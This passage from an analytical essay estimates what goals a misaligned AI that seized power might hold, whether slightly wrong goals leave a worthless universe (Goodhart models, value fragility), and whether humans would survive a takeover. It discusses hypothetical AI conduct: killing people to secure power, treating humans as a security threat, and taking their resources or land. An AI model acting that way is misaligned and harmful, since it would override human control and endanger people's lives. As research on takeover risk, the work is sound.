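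Assuming that a system has taken over changes which goals are likely within each hypothesis, as well as how likely each hypothesis is. If the system has distorted human goals, it is more likely to resemble someone who wants to rule, and less likely to resemble an overeager assistant, than it would be without that assumption. A system that wants its reward counter to stay high forever has far more use for the galaxy's resources than one that wants a high score on its current task. A system with a patchwork of mild preferences is less likely to take over than one whose preferences include at least one large and lasting ambition.

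How far, then, should the evidence from today's models move anyone? One simple method is to ask what the evidence would imply if current models were a fair guide to the conqueror, and then to mix that answer with one's starting view:

new probability = w × (probability if models are a fair guide) + (1 − w) × (starting probability)

where w is the chance that they are a fair guide. A value of about one in three seems reasonable. The conqueror would be far more capable than the models in these experiments, it may have had different training or rebuilt itself, and the takeover has selected it for unusual goals. The table starts from equal odds. Its middle column is a judgement about the evidence, not a measurement.

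| Hypothesis | Starting probability | If today's models are a fair guide | With w = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple alien goal | 25% | 5% | 18% |
| Many strange goals | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Distorted human goals | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| Reward or its proxies | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The last column does not add up to 100% because of rounding. Distorted human goals gain most, because the villain personas have an identifiable source in human text and the preferences that models share are mostly about human matters. The single alien goal loses most, because no experiment has found one. It loses only about seven percentage points because surveys of human concerns could hardly detect such a goal. The odd preferences that Wang and colleagues found are evidence for a patchwork, but they don't raise its share, because Zhou and Ackerman's results make it doubtful that such preferences would drive a system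 to do anything ambitious. The boat-race failure and the avoidance of unwelcome truths support the proxy half of the reward hypothesis but provide little evidence about whether a system would want reward for its own sake.

Someone who expects the system that takes over to be trained much as systems are today might set w at two in three. The probability of distorted human goals would then rise to about 42%, and that of the single alien goal would fall to about 12%. Soares would start with a probability far above 25% for a simple alien goal, and most of that probability would remain with w at one in three.

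## Judging whether a slightly wrong goal leaves a worthless universe

Distorted human goals have the largest share of the estimate so far, at about a third. This is reassuring only if a goal close to human values would lead to a future nearly as good as the one humans would choose, which many people who worry about AI doubt. They think value is fragile, so a future missing even one key part of human values could be nearly worthless. If they are right, a future shaped by a goal that sounds quite humane would be little better than one filled with squiggles.

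### One missing value

The claim that a slightly wrong goal would leave a worthless universe comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Human values have many parts, and nothing in physics guarantees that any of them will be fulfilled. Valuable things exist because something that values them acts to create them. An optimiser that lacks one part of human value will therefore not supply that part, except by accident or as a means to something else. Yudkowsky thinks some parts matter so much that the rest is worth almost nothing without them.

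Suppose a mind has all our values except boredom. It might find the best experience and replay it everywhere it could reach until the end of time. Or suppose a mind lacks the notion that feelings should be about something real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

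Yudkowsky claims that losing any one of several human values would make the future worthless, though not that losing any value at all would. He would welcome a strange future, such as a galaxy of beings who trade unimaginable goods and live lives he could never understand. But wanting a varied and surprising future is itself a human value, and if nothing with power wants such a future, nothing will work to bring it about.

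Some readers object to the boredom example because they think any capable mind needs something like curiosity, since a system that never tried anything new would miss better ways to make paperclips. Yudkowsky's answer relies on a standard problem in machine learning, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds should try them all for a while and then mostly play the best one. With good strategies, the number of pulls spent on worse machines grows only with the logarithm of the total number of pulls, so their share eventually falls towards zero. People, however, want novelty for its own sake, even when it no longer helps them find better options.

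The objection has more force if the odds keep changing, for instance because the AI has alien rivals, or if better paperclips depend on an endless supply of hard mathematics. But perfect play is often dull. In the fastest runs of some video games, the character twitches on the spot until a glitch carries it to the end. Repeating the glitch takes none of the ingenuity needed to find it. An AI with no rivals and billions of years ahead of it would probably spend nearly all of that time repeating itself.

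Katja Grace raised a more general doubt in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). The usual examples leave out a value entirely, such as consciousness, as a person might when hastily writing a definition of the good. Systems that learn from examples seldom make that kind of mistake. A learned model of faces is imperfect, but most of what it generates looks like a face, and a learned model of human flourishing might be imperfect in the same harmless way. Grace also notes that the argument depends on an AI taking over abruptly and keeping its values forever. If AI only gradually became a large part of the world's systems, people could go on correcting it.

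A takeover rules out the gradual correction, but the point about learning still stands. How much it helps depends on what the system does with its learned model. Searching all possible images for the one an image model rates most face-like demands much more of the model than asking it for a typical face, and the search may return a pattern that no person would take for a face. An optimiser that maximises flourishing, by its own concept of flourishing, runs the same kind of search over everything it could build.

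### What "slightly wrong" has to mean

A goal that is only slightly wrong in every possible world does little harm. Let V(w) be how good a world w is by human standards, and U(w) how highly the AI scores it, and suppose the two differ by at most a small amount ε in every world. The best world by human standards then scores at most ε below its true value. The AI picks a world that scores at least as high, and that world's true value is at most ε below its score. So the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best possible world.

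Fragility requires a goal that is nearly right in familiar situations but badly wrong in some others that the AI can reach. For example, the number of people who say they are content is a fair guide to happiness in a town, but such a count would be useless in a universe full of machines that do nothing but say they are content. This is extremal Goodhart, the tendency of a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases to stop tracking it when pushed to extremes. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular version of his law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

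The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the general argument in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). The score an AI maximises may be correlated with true value in the narrow range of cases that shaped its goal, but a powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger range. If the two are unrelated there, the highest-scoring world can be expected to be no better than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worthless to nearly everyone. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because it does not establish when and why the correlation would fail.

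### Selecting hard on a noisy score

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, answer that question for a very simple case. The score is the sum of true value and an error,

U = V + X

where the error X is independent of V. Optimising means picking an outcome whose score is extremely high. If V and X both follow the standard normal distribution, the expected true value of an outcome with score u is

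E[V | U = u] = u / 2

because V and X are interchangeable and must on average contribute equally. A score of 8 comes on average from a true value of 4 and an error of 4, and a score of 80 from 40 of each. Half the effort is wasted, but true value keeps rising for as long as the score does. The reason is that extreme values of a normal variable are so rare. Two fours are about nine million times as likely as an eight and a zero, so the easiest way to reach a high total is to have some of both.

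In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as personal wealth or stock-market returns, extreme values become rare much more slowly than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², while true value is still normally distributed. A score of 100 then requires an error of about 100, which occurs once in 10,000 draws. A true value of 5 would reduce the necessary error to 95, but an error that size is only about 11% more likely, and a true value that high occurs only once in three and a half million draws. High scores therefore come almost entirely from errors. If zero is the average true value of everything the system could have picked, the expected true value is about 0.02 among outcomes that score above 100 and about 0.002 among those above 1,000. Mild selection for high scores raises the expected true value, but harder selection brings it back toward zero.

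*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected true value rises without limit, provided true value itself has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, expected true value falls back to the average. How bad that is depends on the average. For a chatbot, the average is the quality of the answers the model gave before the extra training, which may be quite good, but for an AI that can rearrange galaxies, it is closer to a random arrangement of matter.

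Hard selection on a score never does worse on average than a random pick if the score's errors are independent of true value, but real errors may not be. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of smiles, which normally indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world with far more smiling dummies than humans. In that example, the error is large where people are missing. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the score is right on average at every level of true value, but errors occur only among mediocre outcomes, those with a true value between −1 and 1. Almost every outcome with a very high score is then a mediocre one that the score greatly overrates.

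Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to errors that depend on true value. If true value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then at high scores

E[V | U > u] ≈ u × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

which gives one half again when a and b are equal and c is zero. Among the top-scoring outcomes, the correlation between score and true value shrinks to nothing even while true value keeps rising, so a vanishing correlation does not by itself mean disaster. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true value varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −¼, and every four points of score cost a point of true value.

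They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur mainly where true value is low. True value averages 1 and cannot fall below 0. In one version, outcomes that score above 100 have an expected true value of about one ten-thousandth, and this expected value approaches zero as the score rises. So selecting hard for a high score can produce the worst available result as well as an average one.

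Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of which case is realistic by using two reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 pieces of chatbot text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. Yet earlier experiments had found that the real quality of answers declines when a model optimises such scores hard enough. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because error and quality are not independent. If so, light tails give little assurance that quality will hold up under strong optimisation.

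### Values the goal leaves out

One reason to expect a badly wrong goal to leave little of value is that the things people value compete for resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person but uses limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute its goal includes.

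Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Because diversity and wellbeing are hard to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality. True value rises at first, then declines as the system takes resources from diversity and wellbeing.

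How bad the final state is also depends on how low the neglected attributes can go and how the four attributes combine. In the table, no attribute can fall below zero. The table compares leaving two attributes out of the goal with giving them a tenth of their proper weight, and measures each result against the best the site could do.

| Weight on the two neglected attributes | Each favoured attribute | Each neglected attribute | Value if attributes add up | Value if they multiply |
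|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5.00 | 5.00 | 100% | 100% |
| One tenth | 7.04 | 0.70 | 77% | 4% |
| None | 7.07 | 0 | 71% | 0% |

If total value is the sum of the attributes, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume in the example, even leaving two of them out reduces it by less than a third. If total value is their product, leaving the two out eliminates all of it, and only undervaluing them still eliminates 96%. Undervaluing is the kind of mistake Grace expects from a system that learns.

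Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that the person ends up arbitrarily badly off whichever attributes the goal includes. This requires that some omitted attribute can become very bad before it reaches its minimum. It also requires that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly the case when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses.

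All this assumes that no attribute helps to produce another. If a community's wellbeing brought in advertising revenue, for example, the system would preserve some of that wellbeing. The argument also assumes that the robot always seeks more of the attributes in its goal. The paper's remedies are to stop the robot from altering anything its goal leaves out, or to let the person revise the goal at regular intervals before much damage is done. An AI that has taken over would presumably not allow either remedy.

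### Whether one failure ruins the whole

The results in the table depend heavily on whether values multiply. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that they may, though their subject is how easily a future run by humans could reach most of its potential, not AI takeover. They point out that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal for lack of variety, and a future of endlessly varied happy drones could do so for lack of freedom.

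In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth about 3.4%, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 48%. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.01 on the fifth has an average score of 0.72, but it is worth less than 0.7% of the maximum.

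Under this model, a future can have small errors and still keep much of its value. One that scores 0.9 on all five factors keeps 59%. Nearly all the value is lost only if some factor falls close to zero, and a strong optimiser would be likely to cause that if its goal omitted the factor. The argument for fragility is therefore most convincing when the two models are combined.

The multiplication rests mainly on intuition, and one of their examples suggests a milder effect. They describe a person whose life goes splendidly except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggest that this life may be closer to an ordinary one than to the very best. That is a large loss from a single flaw, but an ordinary life is still worth living. Yudkowsky's argument requires some flaws to be much worse than this. Universal unconsciousness probably is, because nearly everything else people value requires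 somebody to experience it. It is more disputable whether the loss of novelty would be that bad.

"Nearly worthless" can also mean different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future has less than half the value of the best one if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than getting that future for certain. Suppose a hundred billion people live wonderfully in our solar system and the rest of the cosmos is empty. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources may put this at a tiny fraction of the best, since civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Someone who thinks there is a fairly low limit to the value humanity can add might put it at 80%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, for one reason or another, most plausible views make it hard for a future to come close to the best. For example,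 if a view with such a limit tallies good and bad things separately, a single star system's worth of misery could remove most of the value of an otherwise superb universe.

### When a goal fills the universe with one thing

Whether an AI tiles the universe with one thing depends on how the value it places on each extra unit changes as it makes more. If it values each extra unit as much as the last, its goal is linear, and it puts everything into whichever use yields the most value per kilogram, even if the next best use yields 99% as much.

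A linear goal can be complex and valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that anyone whose values are linear in resources should want many copies of whatever arrangement produces the most value per unit of resources. That arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for an age, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Humans with linear values and complete power would also do some tiling. Variety doesn't guarantee value either, since an AI that covered the galaxies with successive digits of π would never repeat itself exactly and would produce nothing that most people want.

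If returns diminish, the AI makes a mixture. Suppose it maximises

10√x + √y

where x and y are the resources it gives to two goals. At the best division, moving a little from one to the other gains nothing, so 10/√x = 1/√y and x is 100 times y. The minor goal gets 1/101 of the total, or about 1%. If the goals were x and y raised to some other power p, the major goal would get 10^(1/(1 − p)) times as much as the minor one. The closer p is to 1, the closer the goals are to linear, and the less is left for the minor goal.

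| How value grows with resources | Share of the minor goal | Out of 20 billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 9% | 1.8 billion |
| Power of 0.5 (square root) | 1% | 200 million |
| Power of 0.9 | One ten-billionth | 2 |
| Linear | Nothing | 0 |

A value with a tenth of the weight could therefore end up with over a billion galaxies, two, or none. Two galaxies would still be an immense amount for anyone who lived in them, but would hardly affect a judgement of the universe as a whole.

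The AI must also have diminishing returns in its own output. Suppose it cares instead about the total number of squiggles anywhere, and a vast number already exist beyond its reach. Its own contribution would then barely change the total. The curve relating that total to how much the AI values it is almost straight over so small a range, so the AI would behave as if its goal were linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about human values that have an upper limit for the universe as a whole.

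Some goals are satiable, meaning they can be completely fulfilled. An AI whose only goal is for one paperclip to exist can leave most of the universe alone, unless it uses everything to become slightly more certain that it has succeeded, like the machine that endlessly recounts its ten paperclips. But the resources it leaves free have no value in themselves, so if nobody else uses them, the universe is as empty of experience as one tiled with paperclips.

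The outcome also changes if an AI has both a satiable goal and one that can always use more resources. Suppose it cares a thousand times more about keeping a museum than about making squiggles, but one planet is enough for a perfect museum. It will look after the museum and turn everything else into squiggles. In general, such an AI will set aside the small share of resources its satiable goals need and use the galaxies for whichever goal can absorb the most, however little it cares about that goal.

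### The likely shape of a trained system's goals

Much of today's training seems to favour satiable goals. A coding task ends when the tests pass, and a conversation ends when the user leaves. Developers often limit the reward as well. Researchers who train systems on Atari games, for instance, commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that such a limit would spoil a system that trades stocks, because it would penalise a large loss and a ruinous one equally. As AI systems run more businesses and research programmes, their developers will have more reason to reward them without a limit.

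Training also gives little evidence about how a system would act at the scale that matters. No system has ever had to choose between one galaxy and two, so training has not directly shaped how one would choose. A goal that seems fully satisfied at the end of a single task could be either "finish this task" or "finish as many tasks as possible", and a system would behave identically under both until it could create tasks for itself. Human goals differ in the same way. Most people want a comfortable house and not a million houses, but someone who wants to save lives may think the millionth life matters as much as the first.

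Hungry goals are more likely than training alone would suggest, for two reasons. First, if a system has several goals, only one has to be close to linear in resources at cosmic scale for the system to be hungry. If it has five goals, each with an independent 20% chance of being close to linear, there is a 67% chance that at least one is. Second, systems with ambitious goals are more likely to attempt a takeover. This effect is weaker if takeover is easy, because a system with modest goals might then attempt one for even a slight benefit.

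The most likely result seems to be a universe devoted almost entirely to one use, with small areas set aside for other goals. A true mixture would require diminishing returns from each use that continue across billions of galaxies, and nothing in current training selects for that.

### The same argument applied to people

If a slight difference in values is enough to make someone else's ideal universe worthless, people have reason to fear one another too. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a universe of repeated bliss, or who see nothing wrong with perfect experiences inside a machine. Yudkowsky thinks either universe would be worthless. If the friends still held these views after careful reflection, they would be paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

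Other disagreements look small until someone has unlimited power. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. They give much the same advice about hospitals, but with the universe at their disposal, one group would fill it with bliss and the other would prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares ordinary moral questions to a stretch of railway that several lines share. The choice of train doesn't matter until the tracks divide and lead to opposite sides of the map. Even two classical utilitarians might differ slightly about which pleasure is best, and each would regard the other's universe as a waste. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person should trust only their present self, since a book or a love affair might change them.

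One reply is that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. Another reply is that selfish and parochial desires are satiable, so once everyone is rich, their more generous values will decide what happens to the remaining resources. That may be right, but then AIs might have satiable desires too. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips if they had the universe to themselves, and he does not conclude that humans are paperclip maximisers to one another.

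The best objection to the general form of the fragility argument is that it should apply to our neighbours as much as to machines, because Carlsmith's formulation of extremal Goodhart includes no measure of how different two sets of values are. Anyone who would prefer a random stranger's ideal universe to a random arrangement of matter must think that something stops the argument from applying to humans. One possible reason is that nearly all humans want somebody to be conscious, and most want friendship and some variety, so their ideal universes would rarely lack the things whose absence is most likely to ruin everything. Another is that many people want others to get what they want, which gives other people's values some weight in their own plans.

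Whether AIs share these safeguards depends on where their goals come from. A system with distorted human goals might well have some of them, but a squiggle maximiser would have none. The comparison also shows that fragility depends on who is judging. A negative utilitarian could regard a galaxy of squiggles as almost ideal, because nothing in it suffers.

If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a future run by humans could also easily lose most of its potential, through a mistake about digital minds or about how many people there should be. That narrows the gap between human and AI rule when both are measured against the best possible future. But a future with only 3% of the value that 20 billion galaxies could hold would still be vastly better than one with none.

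### How much of the argument survives

A slightly wrong goal would leave a worthless universe if a strong optimiser pursued it, more resources always served it better, and it omitted or badly undervalued something that everything else of value depends on, where that thing competes for resources without being useful to the AI. Small errors in a goal don't have this effect in general. After a takeover, people could no longer apply the usual remedy of noticing the problem and changing the goal.

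These conditions are much more likely to hold for some goals than for others. For each hypothesis about the system's goal, the table gives a rough judgement of the chance that nearly all cosmic resources go to one kind of thing. The judgement doesn't cover whether that thing would be worthless, which depends on what it is.

| Hypothesis | Probability given takeover | Chance that one use takes nearly everything |
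|---|---|---|
| One simple alien goal | 18% | 95% |
| Many strange goals | 25% | 65% |
| Distorted human goals | 33% | 55% |
| Reward or its proxies | 23% | 75% |

A simple alien goal is nearly always about the quantity of something. A patchwork of goals probably contains one that always favours using more resources, but two or more goals with steeply diminishing returns would produce a mixture. A system that guards its reward counter could fill the galaxies with monotonous defences. Distorted human goals get the lowest figure because many of them, such as a wish to rule or to be admired, concern particular relationships, and because some would include a taste for variety.

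Weighting each chance by the probability of its hypothesis gives about 70%. The figure for distorted human goals is the least certain, because no experiment has tested what such goals lead to without limits on resources. If it were 30% instead of 55%, the total would fall to about 61%.

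## Estimating whether humans would survive

The estimates so far give a roughly 70% chance that a misaligned AI would put nearly all cosmic resources to one use. People could still survive in that case, because Earth is a negligible part of the reachable universe, and an AI could turn everything else into squiggles while leaving humanity alone. Whether it would do so depends mainly on how much it would have to give up to spare people and whether it has any reason to spare them.

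### Why indifference would be fatal

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people would still have reason to harvest life on Earth for energy. Earth holds little of the solar system's energy, but the AI could mine asteroids without leaving Earth alone. It could harvest anything that yields more energy than the harvesting takes, including forests, crops and animals. According to a figure Soares cites from memory, burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in a day. The extra energy would let the AI launch its probes slightly sooner and reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

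Even an AI that left life on Earth alone could kill it by blocking its sunlight. If the AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the whole sun, Earth would freeze.

People are also a security risk, since they could build a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks removing people would be easier than monitoring them forever as they tried to evade it. A commenter disagrees, because several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. That seems right for an AI that already controls the planet, but it is less reassuring if the AI is still securing its position.

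In reply to the objection that people keep animals, Soares says that farmers keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something more useful. Horses were useful until the car arrived, and then their numbers collapsed. Most of the horses that remain are there because some people like them. An AI that could rearrange human bodies into better workers would likewise keep people only if it cared about them.

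### What sparing people would cost

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He accepts that a takeover could easily kill billions, but thinks Soares should have asked how much an AI gains by killing everyone. Christiano guesses that it gains between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by avoiding delay. Industry that grows as fast as possible would wreck the climate long before anyone finished a Dyson sphere, and keeping Earth habitable might slow that growth by about a month.

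The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that each year of delay permanently loses about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies, so a month loses about one in 60 billion. Redwood Research thinks that keeping people alive in shelters would probably require less than a month's delay, and that preserving the whole Earth would still use less than a billionth of all resources. Storing people as digital copies might use a trillionth.

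Keeping humans alive would take such a small share of an AI's resources that even a very slight preference can decide whether it does so. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that most societies would pay far more than this to protect the environment or to avoid offending gods whose existence they doubt. An AI would only need to care about its creators as much as people care about such things to spare them. But a slight preference for a world without people would be just as decisive in the other direction.

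However, a superintelligence would still need a reason to spare Earth, even if doing so took very few resources. Yudkowsky argues this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), a reply to people who think the size of the solar system will protect humanity. Seen from the sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that left a hole for it in a Dyson sphere would give up that fraction of the sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to send it, and he doesn't have enough money to fund every possible $77 expense.

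Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than it seems. Both accept that an AI that cared even slightly about people might spare them because doing so would take few resources, but that this would not save them if the AI cared nothing for them and gained nothing by sparing them. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly. Christiano could accept a probability as low as 50%, but not 10%. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies, though they do not claim certainty.

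### Three routes to death

Redwood Research's notes give the most explicit calculation and divide the causes of death into three. Industrial expansion could make Earth uninhabitable. The AI could kill people to help it take over or keep power. Or it could actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

For industrial expansion, the notes start with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because someone else would reward it. They then allow a 20% chance that a small motive fails to save them. That gives

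0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70% chance that people are safe from this route. There is also perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. This reduces the failure rate from 20% to 15% and raises the result to 72%. A few AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which brings it to about 75%. In the remaining 25% of takeovers, industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, and in 15% it kills everyone.

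| Route | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation, including those who die in extinctions |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation, if industry has not killed everyone |
| An active wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the 4% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Redwood Research rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, it estimates that about 35% of people die, which adds 26 percentage points to expected deaths. The total is about half of everyone alive.

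The notes do not derive the 35%, but there is another way to check the total. Someone who survives has to survive all three routes. If the routes are independent, and an active wish to kill accounts for about 7% of people in expectation, the share who survive is

0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 0.49

which again leaves about half dead.

The figure for the takeover itself is the least certain. Redwood Research thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI has more reason to kill, because it cannot otherwise be sure of winning, and failed attempts by earlier AIs could add to the deaths. But an AI that builds up its power gradually may need human allies, and mass killing would provoke resistance. Human coups are often nearly bloodless for similar reasons, though coup leaders want a living population to rule and an AI may not.

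These totals also depend on the notes' unusual definition of death, which includes drastic changes to a person's mind without their consent. Scanning someone's brain and running the copy counts as death only if the person would object on reflection. Extinction means every human is dead in this sense within 300 years because of the takeover. It excludes cases where humanity freely chooses to end or to become something else. Someone who thinks a digital copy is never the same person would count more deaths than Redwood Research does, while someone who counts only the death of the body would leave out people whose minds were changed.

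### When a slight preference is not enough

The 85% and the 15% do most of the work in this calculation, and there are several reasons to doubt them.

An AI that cares slightly about people would not necessarily spend even a small share of its resources on them. A commenter on the notes by Redwood Research imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. It would lose eight billion points by killing all eight billion people, as many as it would gain from eight million stars. But it would lose about three galaxies by delaying for a year, which is 300 trillion points if each galaxy has a hundred billion stars. The AI would therefore accept a delay of at most about 14 minutes to save humanity.

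An AI that would give up a billionth of whatever it owned to keep people alive would behave very differently. With 20 billion galaxies, it would give up 20, enough to accept several years of delay. It sets aside a share of what it has, as a person might give 1% of their income to charity whether they are rich or poor. The first AI values people at a fixed number of stars, so the more stars it can reach, the less people count in its decision.

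People often care in the second way, or simply refuse to kill for gain. Few would wipe out a planet of peaceful aliens to gain another galaxy, even if they thought the galaxy could hold far more happiness than the planet. An AI with distorted human goals could acquire a similar refusal, but one that judges only the final arrangement of matter would not, because it would treat people as poorly arranged matter.

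The AI might also care about something like humans without caring about the humans who exist. Soares finds this moderately likely, but expects the AI would then create an optimised substitute for them. He compares it to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it to remove the suffering of wild animals. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that acting nicely 95% of the time does not make an AI 95% nice, because the good behaviour could have many causes, most of which would not lead it to leave people a share of the future.

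This objection is strong against a goal such as "more happy humans", since existing people are unlikely to be the most efficient way to meet it. It is weaker against a goal of leaving existing beings alone, which is a common idea in human writing and is harder to meet by replacing them. Nobody knows which kind of goal training would be more likely to produce. The AI may also have other slight preferences about Earth, such as making it beautiful or filling it with intelligent life, and some of those would be fatal to humans.

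Even slight impatience is another problem. Redwood Research worries about AIs that would lose much more than a millionth of everything they value from a month's delay. An AI would reach that threshold by discounting the future at only about 0.001% a year. At 1% a year, a lower rate than most investors use, a month's delay would lose about one part in 1,200, because it postpones everything the AI will ever do. The small motives in the calculation would then be far too small to justify the delay. Impatient AIs are less likely to take over, but an AI with a discount rate this low could still have ample reason to try.

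A race between AIs could also make protecting people a greater sacrifice, since an AI that stopped to do so might lose its share of the universe to the others. Or an AI might never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at tiny tasks that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, although an AI managing a whole planet's industry might do better.

Together, these problems make a 15% failure rate look too low. Roughly 30% seems more reasonable, even for AIs that have some motive to spare the people now alive.

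### Whether people could earn their keep

An AI might also spare people because they are useful. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, University of Mississippi economist Thompson (2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. Thompson concludes that the AI will take everything from people only if it has no patience and they can neither punish it nor flee to a rival AI.

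A takeover by a single AI rules out punishment and flight, so patience has to do the work. The AI can steal all the zinc now, for a gain of S, and then get only a little, s, in each later period because people have been ruined or have no reason to produce. Or it can tax people lightly enough that they keep working, for a steady T. If δ is how much it values the next period's income relative to this one's, it prefers to tax when

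δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose stealing from humans brings the AI 100 at once and 5 each period afterwards, while taxing them brings in 30 every period. The AI will tax if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.74. Thompson expects a machine that can back itself up and live indefinitely to be very patient, and so to rule as a "rational autocrat". It might limit its own powers so that people would invest more. If it enslaved people, it would still feed them and give them medical care as long as that increased their output.

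The model also includes an AI with only one chance to take anything. Since the AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, people can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on until the AI pays in advance for more.

All of this requires people to produce more for the AI than it could get by replacing them. Thompson defends this with the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. On this argument, an AI should work on starships and leave zinc production to humans, because its attention is more useful there.

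Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the law of comparative advantage assumes both parties exist. In his example, trade in hot dogs and buns saves a productive country one hour of work in 26, and a less productive one five hours in 50. Neither country can clear the other's land and use it for something better. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of their hay.

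Thompson's inequality shows the difference. If machines on the same land would bring in 50 a period after the people were gone, s would be 50 instead of 5. The left side could then never exceed 50, while the right side would still be 70. The people would not be spared however patient the AI was, and a patient AI would have the most to gain from clearing the land. Withholding zinc does not help either, because people who produce only what they need still take up space and sunlight.

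Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. But an AI that had taken over could seize the payment. Thompson's model is most useful for the period in which an AI still depends on human workers, perhaps because it has too few robots. The AI would then have good reason to keep most people alive, but it would lose that reason once it could build its own workforce.

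### Whether anyone else would pay for mercy

Part of the 85% comes from the possibility that someone other than the AI would want humans to survive and would offer the AI something in return for keeping them alive. In the simplest version, an AI that expects to meet an alien civilisation as it spreads through space might keep people, or at least detailed scans of their brains, in case the aliens would trade for them. Even a few aliens who cared about humans could offer enough, since keeping humans would take so few resources.

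In a stranger version, the AI trades with civilisations it will never meet. If each side can predict the other by reasoning about it, a distant civilisation that likes humans might make some paperclips if it predicts that the AI would spare humans in return, and the AI, predicting this, might spare them. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because neither side causally affects the other. The partner could also be human. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, there are other branches of the universe in which people built AI safely, and they might offer similar trades to protect people in the branches where AI was not built safely.

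The deal is easier to picture with simulations. The descendants of a successful humanity could simulate many young AIs that had just taken over a world, and give real planets to those that spared its people. An AI in our world could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests. If sparing humanity costs it one planet and passing the test earns ten, mercy is worthwhile when

10p > 1 − p

where p is the chance that it is in a simulation of this kind. The chance has to be only a little above 9%. If the real cost is several galaxies' worth of delay, the reward would have to grow to match.

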